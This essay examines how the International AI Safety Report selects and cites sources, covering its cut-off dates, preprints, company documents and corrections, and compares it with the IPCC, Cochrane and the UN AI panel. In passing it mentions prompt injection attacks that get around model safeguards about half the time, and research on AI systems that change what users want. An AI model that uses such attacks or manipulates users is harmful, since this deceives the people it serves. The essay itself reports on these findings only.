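The 2026 Report by Bengio and colleagues covers evidence "published before December 2025", but it cites at least one paper that missed this cut-off by a day. Reference 12* is DeepSeek's paper on DeepSeek-V3.2, which has an arXiv number from December 2025. Companies often publish papers on their own websites before posting them to arXiv, so the number alone doesn't show that the paper was late. But DeepSeek (2025) announced the model and its technical report on 1 December, and the model card gives the same release date.

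An earlier version of the model, the experimental V3.2-Exp, met the deadline. DeepSeek released it in September 2025, and according to the model card it has the same architecture as the later version. The writers could have cited the paper on V3.2-Exp, but they cited the December paper, so somebody must have added or updated the entry after the cut-off date.

The exception does no harm in the table where the reference appears, which only lists DeepSeek-V3.2 as an example of a language system. Bengio and colleagues could argue that their cut-off date applies to the evidence behind their analysis and not to lists of products. The exception would matter if they had relied on the paper for a claim about performance. In its announcement, DeepSeek put V3.2 at the level of GPT-5 and claimed gold-medal results in several international competitions for a variant called V3.2-Speciale. Outsiders had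 no time to examine those claims before the cut-off date.

A reader who checks the dates can't tell whether the writers made a deliberate exception or overlooked the rule. The writers could prevent this confusion by stating in the introduction that product examples may be more recent than the evidence.

### The Key Updates

The writers introduced Key Updates, short reports on particular subjects, to cover developments too large for a note. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains that important changes can happen within months or even weeks, which is too fast for a yearly publication.

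| | First Key Update | Second Key Update |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 15 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 |
| Subject | Capabilities and what they mean for risks | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| Lead writers and writing group | 18 people | 13 people |
| Time before the 2026 cut-off date | About six and a half weeks | Six days |

The publication dates come from two PR Newswire press releases, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) and *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

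A Key Update has room to weigh new results against each other, which Bengio couldn't do in his two-page note on o3. The October 2025 update reported that several models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and also that reasoning models' scores had dropped by as much as 65 per cent in one study when researchers rephrased the questions. A policymaker who had read only the note would have learned much more from the update about what such scores mean.

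Both Key Updates use sources much like those in the full editions, including preprints and company documents, and mark industry references with asterisks. Their introductions don't give a cut-off date or a standard for choosing sources, so readers have to rely on dates in the text, such as "as of August 2025" in the statement that the best models answered about 26 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test.

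The Key Updates also seem to have had less outside review. Their acknowledgements list five people who commented on the first update and three who commented on the second, while the 2026 Report lists dozens of organisations as reviewers. These lists may be incomplete, since the Australian government's page for the Second Key Update names four Australian organisations as contributors. Some loss of scrutiny is probably unavoidable in a report meant to come out quickly, but it makes careful attribution more important.

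The Second Key Update handles attribution unevenly. It includes a chart of prompt injection attacks, in which attackers use specially written inputs to get around a model's safeguards. According to the caption, AI developers reported the success rates, and the source is a preprint "cited in" an Anthropic document. In the highlights, the writers state only that "tests show" sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when given ten attempts. A reader of the highlights can't tell that the figure came from the companies, or that the writers took it from a preprint by way of an Anthropic document.

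The larger weakness is timing. The writers have shown that they can publish between editions, but officials can't yet rely on them to do it. The First Key Update came out eight and a half months after the 2025 Report, a long wait if important changes can happen within weeks. The next full edition then followed the Second Key Update by only ten weeks. There appears to have been no Key Update since the 2026 Report; on a page last updated in June 2026, the Australian government still counted only two since January 2025.

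### The preprint that MIT disavowed

Researchers sometimes have to withdraw evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the best-known recent case. Toner-Rodgers reported that scientists at a large US company discovered 44 per cent more materials when they used an AI tool, and that the company's patent filings rose 39 per cent.

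The preprint quickly became influential. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, two of MIT's leading economists praised it, and the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service both referred to it. Others then questioned the data. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It did not publish its review's findings, citing student privacy laws and its own policy.

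| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 November 2024 | Date of the preprint, according to Stanford |
| 5 December 2024 | Cut-off date for the 2025 Report |
| 29 January 2025 | Publication of the 2025 Report |
| Early February 2025 | MIT begins a confidential review |
| 16 May 2025 | MIT disavows the preprint |
| 15 October 2025 | Publication of the First Key Update |

The case is a useful test of the Report's rules, whether or not any edition cites the preprint. The cut-off date might not have excluded it. Stanford's date puts it nine days before the cut-off. MIT also says it was posted to arXiv in November, but the preprint's arXiv number dates from December, so whether it met the cut-off depends on which date the writers use.

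The six quality indicators would probably not have kept the paper out either. It offered an original finding on an important question, cited a wide range of earlier research in economics and machine learning, and had far more influence in its first months than most papers do. None of the indicators covers whether anyone has verified where the data came from, and MIT had no confidence in the data's origin, among other things.

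A ban on unreviewed sources would have excluded this paper. Toner-Rodgers had submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, but no journal had published it when MIT issued its statement. This is a fair argument for strict rules, though referees usually rely on the data and descriptions that authors give them and might have missed the problem too. A less restrictive safeguard would be to require a second source for any striking result based on data that outsiders can't inspect.

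The Report's network of advisers might also have helped. Daron Acemoglu, a senior adviser to both full editions, and David Autor, an informal reviewer of the 2026 Report, are MIT economists whom Toner-Rodgers thanked in a footnote. They told MIT about their concerns and later said publicly that nobody should rely on the findings. But MIT's review was confidential, so other writers were unlikely to know about it before May 2025.

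Withdrawing a preprint can be slow even after the author's university has rejected it. MIT understood that only authors could ask arXiv to withdraw a paper, so it told Toner-Rodgers to make the request. He had not done so by 16 May, and MIT then asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. Before then, someone who checked only the arXiv page could have missed the problem. For a result that supports an important claim, the writers would also need to search for news about the paper.

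### Corrections and superseded versions

The Report appears to have no published corrections policy, although there may be one on its website. Each edition includes an email address for questions, but no explanation of what happens if someone reports an error or a discredited source.

As of October 2025, the public change log on the UK government's page for the 2025 Report listed only the original publication and the addition of translated summaries on 18 February. This could mean that nobody found an error serious enough to correct, or that the writers leave corrections to the next edition. Waiting is risky because officials may go on quoting an old edition for years. If the writers accepted, for example, that the 77 per cent in the 2026 Report describes seven AI systems and not one, they would need somewhere to announce the correction.

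The full editions and Key Updates are on arXiv, which keeps earlier versions, so the writers could upload a corrected version without much extra work. If they included a dated list of changes, anyone who had quoted the old text could see what was different. When a source has been discredited, the writers should also note in the list whether other evidence still supports the claim.

The writers don't consistently replace preprints with their published versions either. Of the first 115 references in the 2026 Report, 25 are arXiv entries dated 2024 or earlier, which left at least 11 months for review before the cut-off date. Some had been published by then, but the Report still cites the preprints. "Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers" (113*), a paper on generating images, appeared at ICML in 2024, and "OpenVLA" (25*), which presents a model for controlling robots, appeared at the Conference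 on Robot Learning that year. The double entry for the audit of dataset licences and the arXiv entry for "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" are further examples.

When a cited preprint is later published, the writers should check that the published version still supports their sentence before they change the reference. Referees may have required a corrected number or a weaker conclusion. If the published version is different and the writers still need the older one, they can cite the preprint with its version number.

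Checking for withdrawn papers would be quicker. The 2025 Report has more than 1,360 references, and at half a minute each, one person could check them all for withdrawal notices in about 11 and a half hours. This would be most useful just before publication, when the evidence is already about two months old.

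## What the reference lists contain and what critics said

The reference lists have grown with each edition. The UK government's Interim Report has 861 references, its 2025 Report has 1,366, and the 2026 Report by Bengio and colleagues has 1,451. The 2026 list is only 6 per cent longer than the 2025 list, but the report's text is much shorter. From the start of the introduction to the start of the conclusion, the 2025 Report takes 189 pages and the 2026 Report takes 132, so the number of references per page rose from about 7 to 11. The Interim Report, which the writers finished in about six months, has almost 13 per page. The per-page figures are rough because the page layouts differ.

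Some works have two entries, so the totals count them twice. In the 2025 Report, a preprint on the performance of Nvidia chips appears as both 1322* and 1356*. In the 2026 Report, at least three papers appear as both a preprint and a published version. One is DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model. The arXiv version (167*) has an asterisk and the *Nature* version (270) doesn't, although both present the same research by the same company.

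### Three samples from the 2026 Report

There seems to be no published breakdown of the references by type, so the figures below come from a hand count of 250 entries. The list appears to follow the order in which the text first cites each source, so consecutive references mostly belong to the same part of the Report. References 1 to 100 come from the opening chapter, on what general-purpose AI is and how it works. References 301 to 400 are mainly about deepfakes and manipulation, which the chapter on risks covers. The last 50 cover subjects such as cyber defence, vaccines and disaster planning, and seem to come from the section on making society more resilient.

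Each entry counts once, in the form the writers cite. An entry labelled as a preprint, or linked to a preprint server, counts as a preprint even if it names an institute or company as its publisher. Journal articles, conference papers and chapters in academic volumes count as reviewed papers. Company documents include system cards, product pages and companies' own reports.

| How the writers cite the source | 1–100 | 301–400 | 1402–1451 |
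|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed paper | 23 | 44 | 18 |
| Preprint | 54 | 42 | 9 |
| Company document | 17 | 5 | 7 |
| Institute, university or government document | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| Blog, news or magazine article | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Book | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Entries with an industry asterisk | 45 | 12 | 8 |

The ratio of preprints to reviewed papers is more than two to one in the first sample and one to two in the last. None of these columns is a reliable estimate for all 1,451 references, because the samples are not random and they differ far too much for one part of the list to represent the rest.

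The subject explains most of the variation. Much of the opening chapter describes models released in 2025, and their developers rarely write about them for journals. Research on persuasion and deepfakes draws on psychology, political science and human-computer interaction, and it often appears in outlets such as *PNAS Nexus* or the proceedings of CHI, a large human-computer interaction conference. The last sample includes journal articles from older fields, on topics such as repairing bridge networks and tax incentives for storing carbon.

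The 45 asterisks in the first sample are also a misleading measure of how far the chapter's argument depends on companies, because 31 of them belong to the first 39 references, nearly all of which identify a particular model or product. Of the other 61 references, 14 (23 per cent) have an asterisk, which is still about twice the rate in the sample on deepfakes and manipulation.

The writers seem to have kept the old threshold for company authors even though the wording changed. Reference 1429* is a preprint by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. If only Clark counts as a company author, the share is exactly half, which earns an asterisk only under the old wording. This is a single case, however, and the asterisk could be a mistake.

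The need for current evidence explains only some of the preprints, since 48 of the 96 in the first two samples date from 2024 or earlier.

### How far to trust the counts

Counting papers by their labels in the reference list overstates the unreviewed share, because some papers labeled as preprints have since been published. Reference 336, a 2024 paper on AI systems that can change what their users want, is labeled as an arXiv preprint, but its link leads to the ICML proceedings. Reference 330, on the sources of AI training data, also counts as reviewed because its ICML version is listed as reference 105. With both papers reclassified, the sample on deepfakes and manipulation has 46 reviewed papers and 40 preprints.

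The first sample changes more. At least four of its preprints have published versions: OpenVLA, "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words", the audit of dataset licences, and the 2014 translation paper by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio. Counting them as reviewed raises the number of reviewed papers from 23 to 27. A proper search would find more. If half of the 42 preprints in the second sample had published versions, the number of reviewed papers there would be 65 instead of 44.

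The writers sometimes replace a preprint with the published version. The Interim Report cites a survey of false statements by language models as an arXiv entry (47*), and the 2026 Report cites it as a journal article, without the asterisk (140). The citation for a paper on whether developers will run out of training data likewise changed from arXiv to ICML. Other citations changed from the published version to the preprint. The Interim Report cites the conference version of "Generative Agents", a paper about simulated people in a small virtual town, and the 2026 Report cites the arXiv version.

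This inconsistency makes editions difficult to compare. Counted the same way, the first 80 references of the Interim Report include 32 reviewed papers, 27 preprints and 18 company documents, while the first 80 of the 2026 Report include 18 reviewed papers, 41 preprints and 15 company documents. The opening of the Report seems to depend more on preprints than it used to, since changes in how the writers cite the same paper could hardly account for such a large shift. But the two openings also cover different material, and the later one has a longer table of recent models.

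Some entries fit two rows. Four preprints in the first sample name a publisher that is not a preprint server: the companies Sakana AI and Google DeepMind, and the research organisations Epoch AI and METR. Classifying by publisher would give 50 preprints instead of 54. The second sample has two such entries, from Anthropic and the research organisation Apollo Research. It also has an article from an American law review (302), which counts here as reviewed, although students edit most such journals and often choose the articles without outside referees. Counting it as unreviewed would hardly change the total, but law reviews matter more in the parts of the Report on liability and regulation.

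Many company papers have no asterisk. At least five of the 23 reviewed papers in the first sample came mainly from company teams but are unmarked: PaLM-E, AlphaFold 3, "Attention Is All You Need", OpenAI's paper on training models with human feedback (63) and Google's paper on chain-of-thought prompting (71), which gets models to write out their reasoning. Adding these five and removing the two asterisks that look like mistakes, on OpenScholar and Octo, gives 48 company sources in that sample. In the second sample, one of the 12 asterisks is on a survey of the British public by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute (304*), which is not a company. The entry just before it, a 2019 report by Deeptrace, has no asterisk, although Deeptrace was a company that sold deepfake detection. The two errors cancel out in the total, but either one would mislead a reader who looked up that source about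 who had an interest in the result.

A count by type also does not show how often the Report's contributors cite their own work. Comparing names shows that at least 10 of the first 100 references, and at least 13 of the 100 on deepfakes and manipulation, have an author who helped write the 2026 Report or advised on it. Cameron Jones, a member of the writing group, is an author of three references in the second sample, and Helen Margetts, a senior adviser, of four. This is partly a sign that the Report recruited the right people, but a writer who judges a colleague's preprint is less independent than a referee should be.

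Finally, the counts give every entry equal weight, whether the writers cite it to identify a chatbot or to support a finding in the executive summary. METR's paper on long tasks is one of 1,451 entries, yet one of the Report's best-known figures comes from it. The counts are therefore a better description of the reference list than of the evidence behind the Report's conclusions.

### What critics wanted done about unreviewed work

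Three months after the Interim Report came out, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) examined its strengths and limits. The paper has 24 authors and grew out of a July 2024 meeting of experts that the Carnegie Endowment held with the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative. It called the interim edition the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of AI's risks and supported continuing the work.

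Some of the critical paper's authors had also worked on the Report. Kwan Yee Ng was in the writing group of the Interim Report and of both later editions, and Scott Singer joined the group for the 2026 Report. The 2025 Report lists a Claire Dennis in its Secretariat, who is probably the same person as the paper's joint first author. The paper's authors said that not all of them agreed with every point.

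The critics mostly agreed with the Report about unreviewed work. They accepted that researchers often publish rigorous and groundbreaking AI research outside peer review so that it has an effect quickly. But they argued that if the Report's writers could not fully rely on peer review, somebody had to vet the sources rigorously instead, which would take a lot of skilled work every year. They wanted independent scientists to hold every kind of source to a high standard before using it.

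Bengio had already promised something similar in his note at the end of the UK government's Interim Report. He expected the next edition to cover more research, synthesise it better and, in some cases, be more explicit about how convincing particular studies were, given their methods. The wider coverage is easy to check, since the 2025 Report has 505 more references than the Interim Report, an increase of 59 per cent. His foreword to the 2025 edition also mentions greater scientific rigour in every section, which is much harder for readers to confirm.

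The promise to be more explicit about methods has been only partly kept. The 2026 Report's table of persuasion experiments does what Bengio described, but the summary's claims about coding and early-career workers do not. The six quality indicators were the closest thing to a published standard for vetting sources, and the 2026 introduction no longer lists them, so critics have more reason to complain about vetting now than they did in 2024.

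The counts support them to some extent. The first 100 references include 54 preprints and 17 company documents, so peer review can't have been the main check on what entered the opening chapter, and someone on the writing team had to judge most of those sources. In the sample on deepfakes and manipulation, the writers could at least start from 44 peer-reviewed papers.

### Company evidence

In his note, Bengio explained that the Interim Report deliberately excluded input from the private sector to avoid conflicts of interest, but still cited research by companies. He acknowledged that this left out the organisations responsible for most recent advances in AI, and invited companies and civil society groups to send evidence for the next edition.

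The policy did not allow a company to comment on a paragraph, but the writers could take the paragraph's main fact from that company's system card. Of the first 80 references in the Interim Report, 30 have an asterisk. If the aim was to protect the text from conflicts of interest, excluding company reviewers addressed the smaller part of the problem, because writers can ignore a reviewer's comment, whereas a company's published test result may be the only evidence available.

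The next edition reversed the policy. The UK government's 2025 Report lists 14 companies as reviewers. The 2026 Report lists 18, including OpenAI for the first time, and the number of civil society reviewers rose from 19 to 30. The Interim Report had named only five outside organisations, all based in the UK, including the government's own AI Safety Institute.

Pouget and colleagues wanted more evidence from companies. They complained that the Interim Report used only published sources and had no way to take in private or classified data, although much of the best information on the newest systems was private. They acknowledged that commercial or legal worries might influence what a company shared. They proposed that a trusted intermediary, such as a national AI safety institute, collect test results and usage data from the companies, remove anything confidential and pass the rest on to scientists.

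Such an intermediary could ask every company the same questions, which would reduce selective disclosure. But it would make it harder for the Report to be open about its sources, as its principles require. Readers can look up a system card and see what the company left out, but they couldn't look up a test result that only the intermediary and the writers had seen. The disavowed MIT preprint shows what can go wrong when a striking result depends on data that others cannot inspect. An intermediary would be most useful if it published its own summary, which the Report could cite like any other document.

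The samples show no sign that the 2026 Report uses private data. All 250 references are to published works. But companies now publish more about what happens on their own systems. The sample on deepfakes and manipulation includes four company threat reports, two from OpenAI and one each from Google Cloud and Anthropic, which describe how hostile users tried to misuse the companies' products (391* to 394*). In 2025, OpenAI also published a study of how people use ChatGPT (117*). The writers therefore have some of the information that the critics wanted, but the companies still decide what to release and when. An outside researcher can't check whether the cases in a threat report are typical or only the ones the company was willing to discuss.

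### Missing disciplines, languages and regions

Pouget and colleagues warned that a better assessment might have to use material in many languages and formats, which would be hard in practice. The samples suggest that the Report has hardly begun to do this. Only one of the 250 entries shows any sign of a non-English source, a Chinese web page about ByteDance's model Doubao 1.5-pro (34*). This doesn't mean that all the work comes from English-speaking countries, since researchers around the world publish in English. The 12 language systems in the opening table include five from China, three from the United States, and one each from Canada, France, South Korea and Switzerland.

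Technical papers are also the easiest foreign work to find in English, because a Chinese laboratory that wants foreign researchers to use its model will describe it in English. A police report on deepfake fraud in Brazil or a local study of AI and jobs in Indonesia probably won't exist in English, and such sources would show whether a risk looks different elsewhere. Five titles in the second sample name a country or its people, and they concern Britain, the United States, Slovakia, Romania and the war in Ukraine. A study of deepfake blackmail in the Philippines is reference 289, just outside the sample, so a slightly different starting point would have given a slightly better result.

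Pouget and colleagues also objected that only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, had taken part, and that the UK had set the procedures alone. Thirty countries nominated members of the Expert Advisory Panel for the Interim Report, and the 2026 Report by Bengio and colleagues names 29, along with the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The United States had a nominee for the first two editions but is not among the countries named in the third.

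The reviewers have changed more. New names in 2026 include the African Centre for Technology Studies, AI Safety Asia, the Indian industry association NASSCOM, Digital Umuganda from Rwanda and Qhala from Kenya. These groups may know of sources the writers would otherwise miss, though reviewers usually see a draft after the writers have chosen most of the references. The Chinese company Zhipu reviewed the 2025 Report, but the 2026 Report lists no Chinese company among its reviewers. Its table includes five language models from China, one of which is Zhipu's GLM-4.5.

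The case that the report neglects some disciplines is less clear. Ciarán Seoighe, who represented Ireland on the Panel, asked for future editions to assess both the social and technical sides of how generative AI affects education, democracy and the way people get information. He also wanted them to consider regulation alongside technical solutions. He considered it a significant omission that the Interim Report didn't discuss the role of human rights assessments before developers build and release AI systems.

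This request for more subjects would also have required different sources, since lawyers and social scientists do most of the research on them. The sample on deepfakes and manipulation partly meets the request. It includes work in law, philosophy, political science and psychology, such as an article on AI-generated propaganda and an interview study of teachers whose students might make fake sexual images of each other. The opening chapter's later references also cover education, including tutoring systems and how AI affects learning in mathematics lessons. But the 2026 Report leaves human rights, fairness and privacy mainly to other assessments.

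### Scope and tone

Seoighe's other objection was that the Interim Report's tone was too negative. He worried that the wording could make humanity's future seem bleak whatever anybody did, and that policymakers would then take less notice. These were the only two entries in the "Differing views" section, and neither was about preprints, company documents or the standard for choosing sources. Other Panel members may still have had doubts about the sources, because the section recorded only disagreements that remained after the Chair and Secretariat had tried to resolve them. A member with doubts about a few references would probably have sent a comment on the draft instead.

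Pouget and colleagues quoted the complaint about tone and added that many governments and companies care at least as much about the benefits of AI as about its risks. The UK government's 2025 Report responded with a paragraph near the front saying that AI helps people and organisations most of the time and in most applications, but the Report kept its focus on risks. The opening chapter of the 2026 Report cites research on AI systems that diagnose illness, help opposing groups find common ground and talk people out of conspiracy theories (118, 135 and 136). These references show that the writers looked at favourable evidence, but can't show whether the tone is right.

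Neither full edition has a "Differing views" section in its table of contents. The Panel may have had no remaining objections, or the writers may have put them in footnotes. Readers of these later editions have no obvious place to look for objections from a government's nominee.

The critics differed on scope. Seoighe wanted the report to cover more subjects. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that the Interim Report left out systems that already affect many people, such as facial recognition and the algorithms that recommend videos or posts, but they proposed two reports rather than having the same team cover everything. The United Nations would produce a broad report with its member states every few years, and independent scientists would produce a yearly one that dealt only with the risks of advanced AI.

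The changes that followed were close to the paper's proposal. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI, and Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 Report to emerging risks, partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work. In the foreword, Bengio credits extensive consultation for the narrower scope but doesn't say who was consulted, so it's hard to tell how much the paper contributed.

The 2026 Report's narrower scope probably made its source base weaker by the usual academic standards. It dropped fairness and privacy, which researchers have studied for decades and have had time to publish on in journals and at conferences, and kept newer subjects. Of the last 40 references in the Interim Report, which are mostly about fairness and privacy, 30 are reviewed papers. Of the last 40 in the 2025 Report, which are about privacy, 27 are. The 2026 Report could therefore have ended up with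 a larger share of preprints even if its writers had applied the same standard to every source as before.

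## How other scientific assessments treat unreviewed sources

Other organizations that produce scientific assessments have also had to decide how to treat unreviewed sources, and most have had far more time. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members are governments, assesses research on climate change. Cochrane, an international network of researchers, publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began work in 2026 and covers many of the same topics as the Report.

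### What the IPCC accepts and refuses

The IPCC (2013) sets out its rules on sources in a one-page annex to its procedures. Authors should give priority to peer-reviewed literature where it exists. They may also use conference proceedings and reports from governments, industry and research institutions, but then have an "extra responsibility" to make sure that the source is sound. The annex evidently reflects the habits of climate science, since it groups even peer-reviewed conference papers, such as "Attention Is All You Need" at NeurIPS, with industry reports.

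Under these rules, newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and blogs, social networking sites, broadcasts and personal communications of results are never acceptable.

The IPCC requires each chapter team to check the quality and validity of every source before using it. If a source isn't publicly or commercially available, the authors send a copy to the IPCC's support staff. Reviewers can ask to see it, and the Secretariat stores it after the report is published in case somebody later reports an error. The same procedures cover papers that a journal is still processing. A source that isn't in English needs an English abstract or summary. Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who don't write any of it but help the authors apply the rules consistently.

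The Report's six indicators give writers more help in judging a source than the annex, which doesn't explain what makes a source good. The IPCC is much clearer than the Report about who has to check sources.

According to *Peer Review* (2022), a chapter in an academic book on the IPCC, most of the literature cited in IPCC assessments has already passed peer review at a journal. The proportion depends heavily on the subject. In the 2001 assessment, peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84 per cent of the references on the physical science of climate change, 59 per cent on its effects and 36 per cent on ways to limit it. The proportion varies by subject in a similar way in the samples from the 2026 Report.

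The preference for reviewed work can also make it harder to use Indigenous knowledge, much of which has never been in a journal. The International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED, 2026) interviewed nine authors who had worked on the IPCC or its counterpart for biodiversity, and concluded that relying on peer-reviewed literature creates "inherent tensions" with this knowledge.

### Confidence and likelihood

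IPCC authors should also use calibrated language, meaning words with agreed definitions. A 2010 guidance note defines two scales. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and combines the evidence for a finding (limited, medium or robust) with the agreement among sources (low, medium or high). The likelihood scale gives probabilities, and authors should normally use it only when they have high confidence in a finding. Its main terms are listed below.

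| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

On this scale, the 2026 Report's statement that AI "very likely" contributed to the rise in phishing would mean a probability of at least 90 per cent.

Neither scale depends directly on peer review. Several good unreviewed studies that agree can justify more confidence than one journal article, which would suit a field like AI safety. However, readers can misunderstand the scales' terms even when they have the definitions. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people who read IPCC sentences tended to take "very likely" to mean well under 90 per cent. They did better when the sentence itself included the numbers.

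### The Himalayan glacier error

The best-known failure of the IPCC's source rules is in its 2007 assessment. The volume on the effects of climate change put the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035, "and perhaps sooner", at "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. In a 2010 letter to *Science*, Graham Cogley and three other glaciologists traced where the claim came from and pointed out that the ice would have to melt about 25 times faster than it had between 1960 and 1999.

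| Date | Document | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Report by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov | An estimate that the world's glaciers outside the polar regions could shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350 |
| April 1999 | *Down to Earth*, an Indian magazine | The same areas with the date 2035, and the claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by then |
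| June 1999 | *New Scientist* | The 2035 date, in an article based on an interview with the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain |
| 2005 | Report by the conservation group WWF | A repetition of the claim in *New Scientist* |
| 2007 | IPCC assessment | The claim and the areas, with WWF as the source |

The IPCC's authors cited a report by WWF, a well-known organisation, without checking the report's own source, which was a magazine article. At least two reviewers queried the passage, but the authors left the date in. The claim never reached the summary for policymakers, and the IPCC withdrew it in January 2010, almost three years after publication.

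The IPCC admitted that its authors had not properly applied its standards, which already covered unreviewed work. An earlier version of the procedures, in a National Academies Press book, allows only "selected" unreviewed literature, under a separate annex. The main problem was therefore that nobody enforced the rule. Calibrated language didn't help either, because the authors attached a strong term to a claim they hadn't checked.

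The case is relevant to the Report because its writers also cite some findings second-hand. For example, the Second Key Update's figures on prompt injection come from a preprint "cited in" an Anthropic document. The six indicators include no instruction to look for the original source.

The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In August 2010 the Council recommended that the IPCC enforce its rules on unreviewed literature more strongly, give more specific guidance on evaluating it, list the types that are unacceptable and flag unreviewed sources in its reports. The IPCC had agreed with this recommendation and decided to carry it out through its procedures and guidance notes, according to the record of its May 2011 session. Notes by an IPCC task group show that authors working on two special reports had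 meanwhile been briefed on unreviewed sources. The IPCC (2011) adopted a full revision of its procedures in Kampala in November 2011.

The IPCC agreed in principle to mark unreviewed work but left the mark out of its main rules on literature. The annex containing those rules now lists unacceptable types of source, but it doesn't require a mark on unreviewed ones, and under it authors are to put all sources in the same reference section. This makes the Report's lack of such a mark less unusual.

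The IPCC also adopted a protocol for correcting errors in 2011. Anyone can report an error to the Secretariat, which passes the report to the current heads of the relevant working group. They consult the original authors. If the authors deny the error, people who didn't write the chapter examine it. The IPCC then publishes a correction if one is needed. If the parties can't agree on a correction, it can publish a "Contested Erratum" that explains the dispute.

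The IPCC's protocol covers only errors that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. The 2026 Report's claim that one AI agent found 77 per cent of the flaws in a contest would qualify, because the correct number of systems was already public. Citing a source that is later discredited might not qualify. MIT disavowed Toner-Rodgers's preprint on AI and scientific discovery in May 2025, so assessment writers who had cited it that January could not have known about the problem. The Report would need a broader policy than the IPCC's to cover such cases.

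### Why Cochrane looks for unpublished studies

The IPCC treats unreviewed work as a source of extra risk, while Cochrane's authors search for it because leaving it out can also lead to wrong conclusions. Researchers and companies are more likely to publish a trial when the treatment appears to work, so a review of published trials alone may exaggerate the benefit.

In a 2008 study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a way that made the results look positive, and only three were published as negative or questionable. As a result, 94 per cent of the published trials (48 of 51) appeared positive, while the FDA had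 judged 51 per cent of all the registered trials positive.

Cochrane requires its authors to search trial registers, where researchers record trials before they know the results, and to include all eligible studies, published or not. It also encourages them to search theses, conference abstracts and other grey literature. Before they start, the authors publish a plan that states the question and the kinds of study that qualify. At least two people independently decide which studies to include, and the review lists important exclusions with reasons.

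A Cochrane team reviewing the influenza drug Tamiflu spent years asking its maker, Roche, for the full, unpublished reports of its trials, because the team could not check some of Roche's claims from the journal articles. Their 2014 review found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, but found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. The company's own documents were the best source because they gave much more detail than the articles. An AI company's system card is usually more like the articles, since it reports the results that the company chose to present.

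After assessing the individual studies, Cochrane's authors use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of the combined evidence for each main outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials normally start at high and observational studies at low. The authors lower the rating if

- the studies have a serious risk of bias;
- their results conflict;
- they tested something different from what the review asks about;
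- the estimate is too imprecise;
- unpublished studies are probably missing.

The third reason, indirectness, would matter a great deal for AI. METR's coding tasks are much less messy than real work, so they give only indirect evidence about what agents can do in a company. A GRADE rating would show that weakness beside the result, whereas the 2026 Report mentions it in the chapter text.

Missing studies are also a problem for AI safety, although they may bias the evidence in both directions. A company has a reason to publish tests that its safeguards passed, while an academic who breaks a safeguard has a better paper than one who tries and fails. AI has no general equivalent of a trial register, so reviewers can't count the missing tests the way Turner and colleagues did.

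### What the UN's AI panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) issued its preliminary report in July 2026, about four months after its first meeting. Its 40 members should follow principles of independence, scientific credibility and rigour when they assess existing research. The panel does not appear to have published a rule on which sources qualify, who checks them or how strong the evidence must be. According to the panel's *FAQ*, members must disclose conflicts of interest and the UN does not review or approve the findings, but the page does not discuss sources.

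The UN could not easily impose its own rule about unreviewed sources, so the members of its AI panel would have to write one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments wanted the UN to provide administrative support, not to drive decisions on the panel's procedures or content.

The preliminary report has 386 numbered references, but some works appear more than once, including one OECD volume that appears three times. The results below are from a hand count of the first 100 references, using the same categories as for the 2026 Report.

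| How the writers cite the source | UN panel, 1–100 | 2026 Report, 1–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed paper | 44 | 23 |
| Preprint | 17 | 54 |
| Company document | 9 | 17 |
| Institute, university or government document | 28 | 3 |
| News, blog or magazine article | 2 | 2 |
| Book | 0 | 1 |

A few entries could go in another row, and the two openings cover different subjects. The UN panel's opening includes education, health and jobs, on which journals and international organisations publish a lot, so its smaller share of preprints is not evidence of a stricter rule. Many of its institutional documents are also working papers that no journal had reviewed before their release.

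The panel also sometimes cites a more formally published version of a source than the 2026 Report does. For METR's research on long tasks, the Report cites arXiv, while the panel cites both METR's web page and a version in the NeurIPS proceedings (11). But for DeepSeek's R1 model, the panel cites the arXiv paper (375), although *Nature* had published the research.

The International AI Safety Report doesn't mark which of its sources come from companies. Six of the first 17 references are documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reference 214 is an OpenAI "company communication" about a funding round, with no link, so a reader can't tell where to find it. The IPCC's rules would require authors to supply a copy of a source that wasn't public.

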